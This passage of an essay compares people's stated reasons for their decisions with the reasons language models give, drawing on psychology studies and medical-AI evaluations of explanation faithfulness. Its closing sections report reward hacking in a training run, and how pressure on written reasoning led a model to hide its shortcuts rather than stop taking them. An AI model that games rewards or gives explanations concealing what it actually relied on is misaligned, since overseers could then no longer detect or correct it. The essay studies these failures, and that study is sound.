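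Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In several experiments, participants may have been right that something else mattered more than the factor the researchers varied. The researchers had also looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

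*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds to the usual reading of the stocking study. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection should only be expected to reveal the process. A shopper might know exactly how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position affected her choice. The argument may show that the study doesn't discredit introspection, but it doesn't make stated reasons a better yardstick, because the reasons that actually lead to a decision are among its causes.

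The best evidence for people's self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two movies. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices.

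The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower when those participants were excluded (0.75 and 0.82). When the researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' average prediction of the correlation was 0.44.

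Morris and colleagues also ran the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They paid observers to work out the weights from each participant's choices. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for movies, so participants knew something about their own choices that observers couldn't infer.

However, the conditions favored accurate reports. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every attribute was labeled on the screen. They didn't ask about influences like the position of a pair of stockings. People may report fairly well on facts they deliberately weigh but badly on influences they would never suspect. If so, a clinician's statement that poor sleep affected the diagnosis deserves more trust than the same clinician's denial that the vignette's sentence order did.

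### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) collected reasons that could not all be true. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

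When the face participants had chosen was swapped for the one they had rejected, they failed to notice 87% of the time, and 70% of the swaps were still undetected after the experiment ended. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Many participants went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. But others cited features of the face they had originally chosen, so some of their reasons may have been real.

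A listener would struggle to tell people's reasons for their real choices from their reasons for swapped ones. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of the two found no significant difference in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion. This doesn't show that people also invent their reasons for real choices, but it means an explanation's fluency and confidence are poor evidence that it is accurate.

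*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer choices, moral decisions and self-reported symptoms. The symptom results matter most for diagnosis, because they suggest that some patients would accept and explain a questionnaire answer they never gave.

People may not really be blind to the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports behavioral evidence and pupil measurements suggesting that people detect some swaps without saying so. Some participants may therefore be going along with the experimenter. Their stated reasons would still be false, but because of social pressure rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Choosing between faces was also a matter of taste, with little at stake. A clinician who had just diagnosed depression would probably notice if a colleague handed back a chart that said "thyroid disorder".

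### Knowing a cause without knowing how it works

People can also overestimate how much explanation lies behind a reason. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step account of how each one works. Participants rated their understanding lower afterward, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth.

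In a survey of what people believe causes illness, a respondent who blames depression on a chemical imbalance may be unable to say which chemicals are involved or how they affect mood. If a model gives the same cause with a paragraph of detail about neurotransmitters, a coder would put both answers in the same category. The answers do share a cause, but the respondent never held most of the beliefs in the model's answer. Asking people how the cause leads to the illness, as well as what the cause is, would show how much of the model's explanation they share.

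### Working out what clinicians rely on

Ablation is harder with people than with models. A clinician who sees the same patient twice, with one symptom missing the second time, will probably remember the first diagnosis. Judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, avoids this problem by having each clinician judge many different patients. In *An Experimental Study of the Clinical Judgment of General Physicians*, for example, Fisch, Hammond and colleagues gave 15 physicians the symptom profiles of 80 depressed patients.

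The researcher then uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce each clinician's ratings:

rating = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a finding, such as poor sleep, and each w is the weight the clinician gives it. If a clinician's estimates of the probability of depression are 12 points higher for patients who sleep badly than for otherwise similar patients who sleep well, the weight of poor sleep is 12. The findings have to vary independently, because if every patient with low mood also slept badly, the researcher couldn't tell from the regression which finding the clinician was using. Finally, the researcher asks the clinician how much each finding mattered and compares the answers with the weights.

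A simple weighted sum of the findings often predicts clinicians' ratings well. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish general practitioners and back pain, such a sum explained on average 78% of the variation in ratings of severity and 71% in ratings of the risk of future disability. The sum shows which findings affected the judgment, but as *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* points out, it doesn't necessarily describe what the physician was thinking.

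Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, applied the method to decisions about treatment. They recruited 35 general practitioners around Plymouth, in England, and showed each of them 130 imaginary patients with high cholesterol. For each patient, the doctors saw 13 facts and rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards, they said which facts had made them more or less likely to prescribe, and how strongly. The table shows the results for six of the facts:

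| Fact about the patient | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34 doctors) | Significant positive weight (of 33 doctors) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 0.17 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 0.09 |

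Doctors described the role of cholesterol accurately but overstated the role of several other factors. Nearly all said that family history counted, and they gave it a median importance of 7 out of 10, the same as diabetes, but its average weight in their judgments was less than half that of diabetes. Doctors were usually right when they said a fact had played no part, but not reliably right when they said it had.

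Evans and colleagues think that the doctors knew these risk factors were relevant but couldn't weigh so many at once. That is plausible, but the counts in the table exaggerate the gap, because a weak influence can easily miss statistical significance. If the 13 facts explained half the variation in a doctor's ratings, which is a guess, a weight would have to be at least about 0.13 to be significant. Some doctors probably did use family history, but less than they thought.

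The regression also assumes that every doctor adds up the facts. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, only 40% of participants made choices that way, and the rest used shortcuts. Morris and colleagues argue that older research underestimated people's self-knowledge partly because it overlooked these shortcuts. Even so, comparing a model's explanations with doctors' stated reasons can be seriously misleading. A model that cited family history to explain its advice would have matched the stated reasons of 31 of the 34 doctors, but family history had a clear effect on the decisions of only seven.

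When doctors accurately report how much weight they give each piece of evidence, they may just be repeating what they learned. Nisbett and Wilson made this point about clinical psychologists, whose reported weights partly matched their real ones in earlier studies. They suggested also asking clinicians which weights an average colleague would use. If those answers predict a clinician's judgments as well as the clinician's own reported weights do, the self-report adds nothing.

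### Causal theories behind a diagnosis

Clinicians can also depart from the rules they learned. The American psychiatric manual mostly counts symptoms, regardless of which symptom causes which. In *Clinical Psychologists' Theory-Based Representations of Mental Disorders Predict Their Diagnostic Reasoning and Memory*, Kim and Ahn (2002) tested whether clinicians do the same. They asked clinical psychologists and trainees to draw how they thought the symptoms of various disorders affect one another. The same clinicians later judged how likely imaginary patients were to have each disorder.

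Clinicians gave more weight to symptoms that, in their own theories, caused other symptoms. They considered a patient with these central symptoms more likely to have the disorder than a patient with peripheral ones, even when the manual treated the symptoms as equally important. They also remembered the central symptoms better.

A clinician who believes that low mood causes the example patient's poor sleep and weight loss might justify the diagnosis by citing all three symptoms, as the manual requires, while relying mostly on the low mood. A model that gave the three symptoms equal weight would match the clinician's explanation better than it matched the clinician's judgment. But the clinicians' drawings predicted their diagnoses, so their general accounts of the disorder did reveal something about the reasons they actually used. Researchers who want to know how clinicians diagnose may learn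 more by asking how the symptoms fit together than by asking for a list.

Other factors also influence judgments, but few clinicians would think to mention them. *Effects of three types of potentially biasing information on symptom severity judgments* (2002) reports that raters judged patients' current depressive symptoms as less severe when they knew the patient had a clear history of depression. Raters usually gave higher scores when patients looked and acted depressed, even for symptoms that this behavior shouldn't affect, such as changes in appetite and thoughts of suicide.

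### Four ways to compare people with models

Since both people and models have stated and operative reasons, there are four possible comparisons:

| | Model's stated reasons | Model's operative reasons |
|---|---|---|
| People's stated reasons | Does the model give the reasons that people give? | Does the model rely on the facts that people say matter? |
| People's operative reasons | Does the model name the facts that change people's verdicts? | Do the same facts change the verdicts of both? |

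Most studies compare the reasons people state with the reasons models state, as DeLucia and colleagues did with clinicians and chatbots. High overlap shows that the model's explanations will sound familiar to people, but it can't show that the people or the model used those reasons. For example, a doctor and a model could both cite family history when it affected neither decision.

Comparing the reasons people give with the factors that affect a model's diagnosis can reveal a bad shortcut. If clinicians say they rely on symptoms, but ablation shows that the model's diagnosis depends on the lost job, the developers have a fault to fix. But a mismatch doesn't always mean that the model weighs evidence differently from people. A model that gave family history very little weight would conflict with the reasons the Plymouth doctors gave, but it would use family history much as they did.

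A researcher can also check whether the model's explanations name the facts that change people's verdicts, including those people overlook when they explain themselves. Suppose a model explains a high rating for suicidal thoughts by saying the patient looked sad. This may be a better account of how human raters judge than the raters would give. But it isn't evidence that the patient's appearance influenced the model, which may have learned about this bias from psychology papers.

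Comparing the operative reasons of people and the model shows whether both would change their verdicts for the same patients, so it is the best guide to whether they will make the same mistakes. But agreement isn't necessarily good. Of the 33 doctors studied by Evans and colleagues, 11 were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Some doctors asked why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves. A model with the same operative reasons would also be less likely to prescribe to smokers.

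The results for people and models can't be compared directly because they were measured differently. The models tested by Matton and colleagues had faithfulness scores of 0.30 to 0.50 on medical questions, and these scores depended on how often the models mentioned each fact. For people choosing homes and movies, the average correlations were 0.57 to 0.86, but these people rated the importance of every attribute on a list. A fair comparison would give clinicians and models the same vignettes and ask both to rate the same findings.

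### Comparing judgments without asking for reasons

Two studies compare how people and language models reason about causes, and neither study relies on anyone's explanations. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, all now old, and *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20. Both used the same 48 students' answers as the human baseline.

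The task involves two independent causes of one effect. In one story, living in a big city and having little interest in religion each lead to social mobility. Participants learn whether some of these are present and then rate, from 0 to 100, how likely another one is. None of the 11 questions has a single correct answer, because the stories don't give probabilities, but sensible answers should follow certain patterns.

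One of these patterns is explaining away. Suppose that depression and a thyroid disorder each cause fatigue, and that each affects 20% of a clinic's patients independently. The researchers' 2026 study uses this formula for the probability of the effect:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something else produces the effect. With strengths of 0.8 and b at 0.1, fatigue affects 10% of patients with neither illness, 82% with one and 96% with both. The probability that a tired patient has depression then depends on what the doctor knows about the thyroid:

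- 47% if the doctor hasn't tested it
- 67% if a test rules out a thyroid disorder
- 23% if a test confirms one

A confirmed thyroid disorder explains the fatigue, so depression becomes less likely. The gap between 67% and 23%, or 0.44, measures the strength of explaining away.

The students showed a gap of only about 0.1. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, treating one cause as a sign of the other. GPT-3.5's answers still correlated at 0.46 with the students' across all the questions, so an overall correlation can hide a reversal in one important pattern. In the 2026 study, most models explained away more strongly than people.

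People also tended to judge one cause more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. This is hard to defend because the causes were supposed to be independent. Most of the newer models didn't make this mistake.

Dettki and colleagues found that people allowed more for causes that the story didn't mention, whereas most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. The instructions didn't specify which approach was right. The students also answered on a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their answers near the middle and made the gap look smaller. For these reasons, we can't yet conclude that the models reason better.

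Allowing for other causes can justify weak explaining away. If half the patients with neither illness were tired, b would be 0.5. The probability of depression would then be 31% after a normal thyroid test and 21% after an abnormal one, a gap of only 10 percentage points. A doctor who knows how many things cause fatigue would be right to respond this weakly. A model that used the lower value of b would put the probability of depression after a normal test at 67%. Its explanation might still use the same words as the doctor's, that the patient is tired and the thyroid is normal.

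## Does agreement with people show that an explanation is faithful?

Suppose a model diagnoses depression in the example patient and cites low mood, poor sleep and weight loss, just as a clinician would. It is tempting to conclude that the model used those symptoms. The argument has four steps:

1. The model reached the right diagnosis.
2. It gave the reasons that experts give.
3. A model that hadn't used those reasons would be unlikely to give them.
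4. So the model probably used them.

Researchers can compare a model's answer with experts' answers to check whether the diagnosis is right and whether the reasons match. The assumption that a model would give these reasons only if it had used them is doubtful, because language models learn from textbooks, case reports and online discussions that explain depression in exactly these terms. They can reproduce the explanation whatever led them to the diagnosis. The assumption would be fair for a machine that had never come across a human explanation, because it's hard to see how it could name the right symptoms without having used them.

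### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that assumption:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | used) / P(match | not used)

Suppose a developer thinks a model is as likely to use the symptoms as not, and that a model that uses them cites them 95% of the time. If a model that doesn't use them cites them only 10% of the time, an explanation that cites the symptoms, as people's explanations do, raises the probability that the model used them from 50% to about 90%. If a model that doesn't use them cites them 90% of the time, because people cite them when they write about depression, the probability rises only to 51%.

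The higher figure is probably closer to the truth for language models. In the melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked but still cited textbook signs of melanoma to explain the classifier's diagnoses.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, uses the phrase "a predictor followed by a narrator" for a system that predicts a decision and then writes plausible reasons for it. Wang writes about language models that explain people's choices, for example between gambles, but the same problem arises when a model explains its own diagnosis. The model can reach the diagnosis in one way and then write whatever reasons usually accompany it. Wang argues that evidence for an explanation should distinguish it from rival explanations of the same result. If a model given only the case and the diagnosis could write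 equally good reasons, good reasons don't show how the original model reached the diagnosis.

Wang suggests swapping the outcome as one test. A researcher could tell the model that the example patient has a thyroid disorder and ask it to explain why. If the model cites the weight loss and poor sleep just as fluently, its explanation of depression was weak evidence of how it reached that diagnosis.

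*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points out that a problem may have a single natural solution, which a competent model will find. Even a model that has only learned to write human-sounding explanations will then still describe its own method correctly, because its method is the human one. In the paper, models that imitated human explanations scored about as well on faithfulness as models further trained to follow instructions, doing better on one dataset and worse on another.

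A match between a model's explanation and the reasons people give is stronger evidence that the explanation is faithful when there are few ways to reach the diagnosis. A model that diagnoses acute hepatitis B in a patient with a positive blood test for it probably used the test. A model diagnosing depression has more shortcuts available, such as relying on a lost job or the patient's sex. Even when the standard explanation is accurate, it isn't a reliable guide to how the model reaches its diagnoses, because it would stay the same if the model began to rely on a shortcut for some patients.

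The assumption is safer for heat maps, since developers don't usually train them on regions that experts have marked. The melanoma model by Chanda and colleagues was an exception. If a map keeps highlighting a small lesion, the network most likely responded to that lesion. But a heat-map method might also highlight conspicuous shapes regardless of what the network has learned. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check for this by scrambling the network's weights and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it didn't depend on what the network had learned.

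Lago and colleagues compared two heat-map methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. The method whose maps matched the lesions better also did better on tests of faithfulness. This is weak evidence for a general link, because the study tested only two methods on one network, and that network had learned to find lesions from images that contained nothing else to find.

### Ten models and 300 hospital patients

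In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) relied on a version of the argument from agreement. They gave ten leading models of late 2025 the records of patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including notes, laboratory results and scans. For 300 of these patients, pairs of specialists had agreed on a diagnosis and written down their reasoning. A jury of three language models scored each model's answers from 1 to 5. The diagnosis score measured agreement with the specialists' diagnosis, and the reasoning score measured how well the model's causal explanation and key findings matched the specialists' reasoning.

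The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues say that whether the models reason like physicians is too deep a question for their study. But they conclude that the tight connection between the scores "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

That doesn't follow, because a predictor and a narrator would produce the same correlation. A narrator writes reasons that suit the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, they will usually resemble the specialists' reasons, and if it is wrong, they usually won't. Here are invented results for 100 patients:

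| | Reasons match | Reasons don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 56 | 4 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 3 | 37 |

The correlation is (56 × 37 − 4 × 3) / √(60 × 40 × 59 × 41) = 0.85, even though the narrator's reasons did not influence any diagnosis.

The scores wouldn't show this pattern if the model's explanations gave the same generic reasons for every patient. They also wouldn't show it if the model often reached the right diagnosis through a shortcut and its explanations described that shortcut, because its diagnosis scores would be high and its reasoning scores low. But they could show it if the model used shortcuts and its explanations gave the standard reasons instead.

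The scoring may also have inflated the correlation. The same jury gave both scores, and a judge who knows that a diagnosis is wrong is likely to mark down the reasoning as well. The jury's reasoning scores correlated less strongly with specialists' reasoning scores (0.66, on a sample of 300 answers) than with the jury's own diagnosis scores. The paper is also inconsistent, because it defines the reasoning score as a match with the specialists' reasoning but says that the jury had no access to that reasoning. If so, the jury could have judged the match only by guessing how the specialists would have explained their diagnosis.

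An explanation can get a top score even if it doesn't show that the model used the evidence it mentions. In one published example, a patient had sudden weakness on the right side and trouble speaking. The specialists diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery, partly because the brain scan showed no bleeding. The model gave the same diagnosis but wrote that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", without saying what the scan showed. Specialists gave its reasoning 5 out of 5. Anyone who knew the diagnosis and had read the notes could have written the same sentence without looking at the scan.

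A mistake in the study provided better evidence about what the models used. Bassett and colleagues found that they had supplied the written radiology reports as images too small to read, so they ran the cases again with legible ones. Of the seven models with results for both versions, six scored higher with legible reports, by 0.09 to 0.37 points overall, so most of the models did use the reports. Claude 4.1 Opus scored about the same either way, but gains on some cases may have offset losses on others.

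Researchers could use this accident to test faithfulness. For each patient, they would check whether the model's explanation cited the radiology report and whether its diagnosis changed when the report became illegible. If diagnoses changed more often for patients whose explanations cited the report, the citations would help show which diagnoses depended on it. Researchers could also have another model explain the diagnoses, which it hadn't made, and have the jury score those explanations. If the correlation were again about 0.85, it would be no evidence of how the original models reached their diagnoses.

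Even a successful test wouldn't show whether the models were matching patterns. A model that had only learned to associate certain blood results with hepatitis B would be matching a pattern, but its explanation would still be faithful if it cited those results.

### Are faithful explanations also more human?

The strongest evidence for a link between agreement and faithfulness comes from outside medicine. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from two families, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, and the other was to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Each test had three stages:

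1. The model answered the question.
2. It made the smallest edit to the text that it thought would change its answer.
3. It answered the question again for the edited text, without being told about the edit.

The researchers counted an edit as faithful if it changed the answer, and called the share of such edits the flip rate. They also measured overlap with human reasons as the share of edits that fell within passages people had marked as evidence for the answer.

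Larger models did much better on both measures. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family:

| Task and family | Flip rate | Overlap with human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LLaMA | 4.2% → 89.3% | 33.4% → 50.0% |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12.4% → 87.3% | 29.8% → 58.5% |
| Sentence pairs, LLaMA | 19.8% → 88.5% | 25.7% → 50.5% |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen | 51.4% → 93.6% | 34.1% → 49.8% |

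Model size had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the flip rate and 0.78 with overlap. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations are also more like the ones people give.

But size could explain both improvements. If size were the only thing connecting the flip rate and overlap, we would expect a correlation of roughly 0.87 × 0.78 = 0.68 between them. We need comparisons within the same model to find out whether agreement is itself a sign of faithfulness.

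The study allows this because the researchers tried three prompts with every model. Averaging their published results over both tasks and all ten models gives:

| Prompt | Flip rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text | 62% | 40% |
| Edit the text, in the same conversation as the original answer | 65% | 43% |
| List the words that caused the answer, then edit only those | 63% | 46% |

Asking the model to list the decisive words first produced the edits most like people's but hardly changed the flip rate. Kalyvas and colleagues say this prompt lowered faithfulness. On average, it did so only compared with the prompt that continued the conversation, but the drop is clearer for the larger Qwen models. For the three largest, listing the words first increased overlap and reduced the flip rate on both tasks compared with the plain request. The 32-billion-parameter model's overlap on film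 reviews rose from 43% to 60%, while its flip rate fell from 92% to 82%.

One measure can also rise with model size while the other barely changes. On film reviews, overlap rose from 40% for LLaMA's 8-billion-parameter model to 50% for its 70-billion-parameter model, but the flip rate stayed at about 90%. On sentence pairs, Qwen's flip rate rose from 84% with 7 billion parameters to 94% with 72 billion, but overlap only rose from 48% to 50%.

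The flip rate partly measures skill. Changing "dull" to "engaging" throughout a review will make it read as positive to any competent reader, including a model that based its original answer on some other word. A small model may fail because it writes a poor edit rather than because it misjudges its own reasons. Larger models are better at the task and at editing, and they probably rely more on the words that people consider important. These advantages would improve both measures even if the models had no special insight into how they reached their answers.

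Other research is mixed on whether larger models give more faithful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict how it will answer related questions. The explanations helped for every model tested, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that explanations contain information about a model's behavior, and the test doesn't depend on whether people would give the same reasons. Weak models gave less faithful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models weren't consistently more faithful. Matton and colleagues found that the oldest model they tested had the highest faithfulness score. These results may conflict partly because, as Sun notes, the tests rest on different assumptions and may measure different aspects of faithfulness.

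### When a model's reasons differ from people's

An explanation can be faithful even when experts disagree with it. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A heat map that marks this information looks absurd to a radiologist, who expects it to mark the tumor. But the map accurately shows what the classifier used, and the fault is in the classifier.

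There are four possible combinations, if "plausible" means that clinicians would give the same reasons:

| Explanation | Example | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | A model relies on eight weeks of low mood, poor sleep and weight loss, and cites them. | Nothing |
| Plausible but unfaithful | A model relies on the lost job, but cites the symptoms. | The model and the explanation |
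| Implausible but faithful | A classifier relies on patient information in the background of a scan, and the heat map marks it. | The classifier |
| Implausible and unfaithful | A model relies on the symptoms, but says that the patient's age decided the diagnosis. | The explanation |

Lago and colleagues recommend testing plausibility and faithfulness independently, but testing plausibility first and having medical experts evaluate only the methods that pass both tests. This saves experts' time, but it conflicts with their own example. If a classifier always relied on background information, a faithful heat-map method would fail the plausibility test every time, and the developer might discard the method instead of the classifier. It would be safer to test faithfulness first, or to judge heat-map methods on a network already known to use the right evidence.

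An explanation that differs from the reasons clinicians give can be more believable than one that matches them. A model that has learned to write like a clinician will seldom say that it followed a user's hint, so when it does say this, it is probably not just imitating clinicians. Claude said it had followed the hint in about half of the hint tests by Afolabi and colleagues. Such an explanation deserves to be taken seriously, but it could still be wrong. A researcher can test it by removing the hint, or by blanking out the background of the scan if the explanation cites that, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

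Clinicians can find an explanation implausible even when it is faithful and the model is using a valid sign. For example, a model might detect depression partly from small changes in speech that clinicians don't listen for. A faithful explanation of a bad shortcut looks much the same to them. To tell the two apart, a researcher can test the model on patients from elsewhere. A real sign of depression should still work at another hospital, but a shortcut such as relying on how one hospital labels its scans will probably fail.

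The experts can also be wrong. Bassett and colleagues picked 20 patients for whom the models and the original specialists disagreed most, and asked their most senior specialists to decide. Nine of the ten models agreed more closely with the senior specialists' diagnoses than the original specialists did. The sample is small, choosing the most extreme disagreements makes the original specialists' errors easier to find, and the senior specialists had seen the models' diagnoses. Still, a low score for reasoning on these patients would often have meant that the model disagreed with a mistaken account of the case.

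### Training a model to give people's reasons

Developers can directly raise a model's agreement with people by training it on human explanations. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) did this with everyday decisions about whether to bend a rule. In one scenario, a friend has asked for flour that costs no more than $10, and the cheapest costs $10.01. While 92% of the people who answered this version would buy the flour, language models almost never made such exceptions.

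The researchers collected decisions and reasons from 303 people in ten scenarios. They then fine-tuned two models, training GPT-4o further on 50 human explanations per scenario and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 303. To compare human and model explanations before and after fine-tuning, they turned each explanation into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the average human vector and the average model vector. After fine-tuning, the similarity was between 0.99 and 1 in every scenario.

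Comparing averages can't show that the explanations were almost identical, because two sets can have the same average without matching case by case. This is another form of the pooling error. Style also affects the measure, and people's answers were short and informal, at about 18 words.

The models' decisions didn't match people's nearly as well. The table shows the average gap between the models' and people's rates of refusal, in percentage points:

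| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers and explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |

Training on explanations clearly changed how the models decided, including in scenarios that weren't in the training data, so it affected more than the wording of their explanations. But Gemini's decisions came closer to people's when it learned from their answers alone, even though only the training on explanations taught it to write reasons like theirs. The models also gave their reasons after answering yes or no, so the written reasons couldn't have influenced that answer.

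DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues didn't test whether the new explanations were faithful. A clinical version of this training would make agreement almost useless as evidence of faithfulness, because the model would have learned to give clinicians' reasons whether or not it used them.

Researchers can train models for faithfulness instead. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models on explanations built to reflect which words influenced their own predictions. Nobody has perfectly faithful explanations to train on, so the researchers aimed only for explanations more faithful than the models' originals. This at least bases the training on what the model does rather than on what people would say.

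Training can also remove a reason from a model's written reasoning without removing the reason's influence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google analyzed the run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on written reasoning. The run involved reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

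Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

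A developer of diagnostic software could cause the same problem with good intentions. Suppose clinicians mark down every explanation that mentions the lost job, and the developer trains the model on their ratings. The model may stop relying on the lost job, or it may only stop mentioning it. Either way, its explanations would agree better with clinicians' reasons, but in the second case the developer would lose the easiest way to notice that the model still relies on the lost job.
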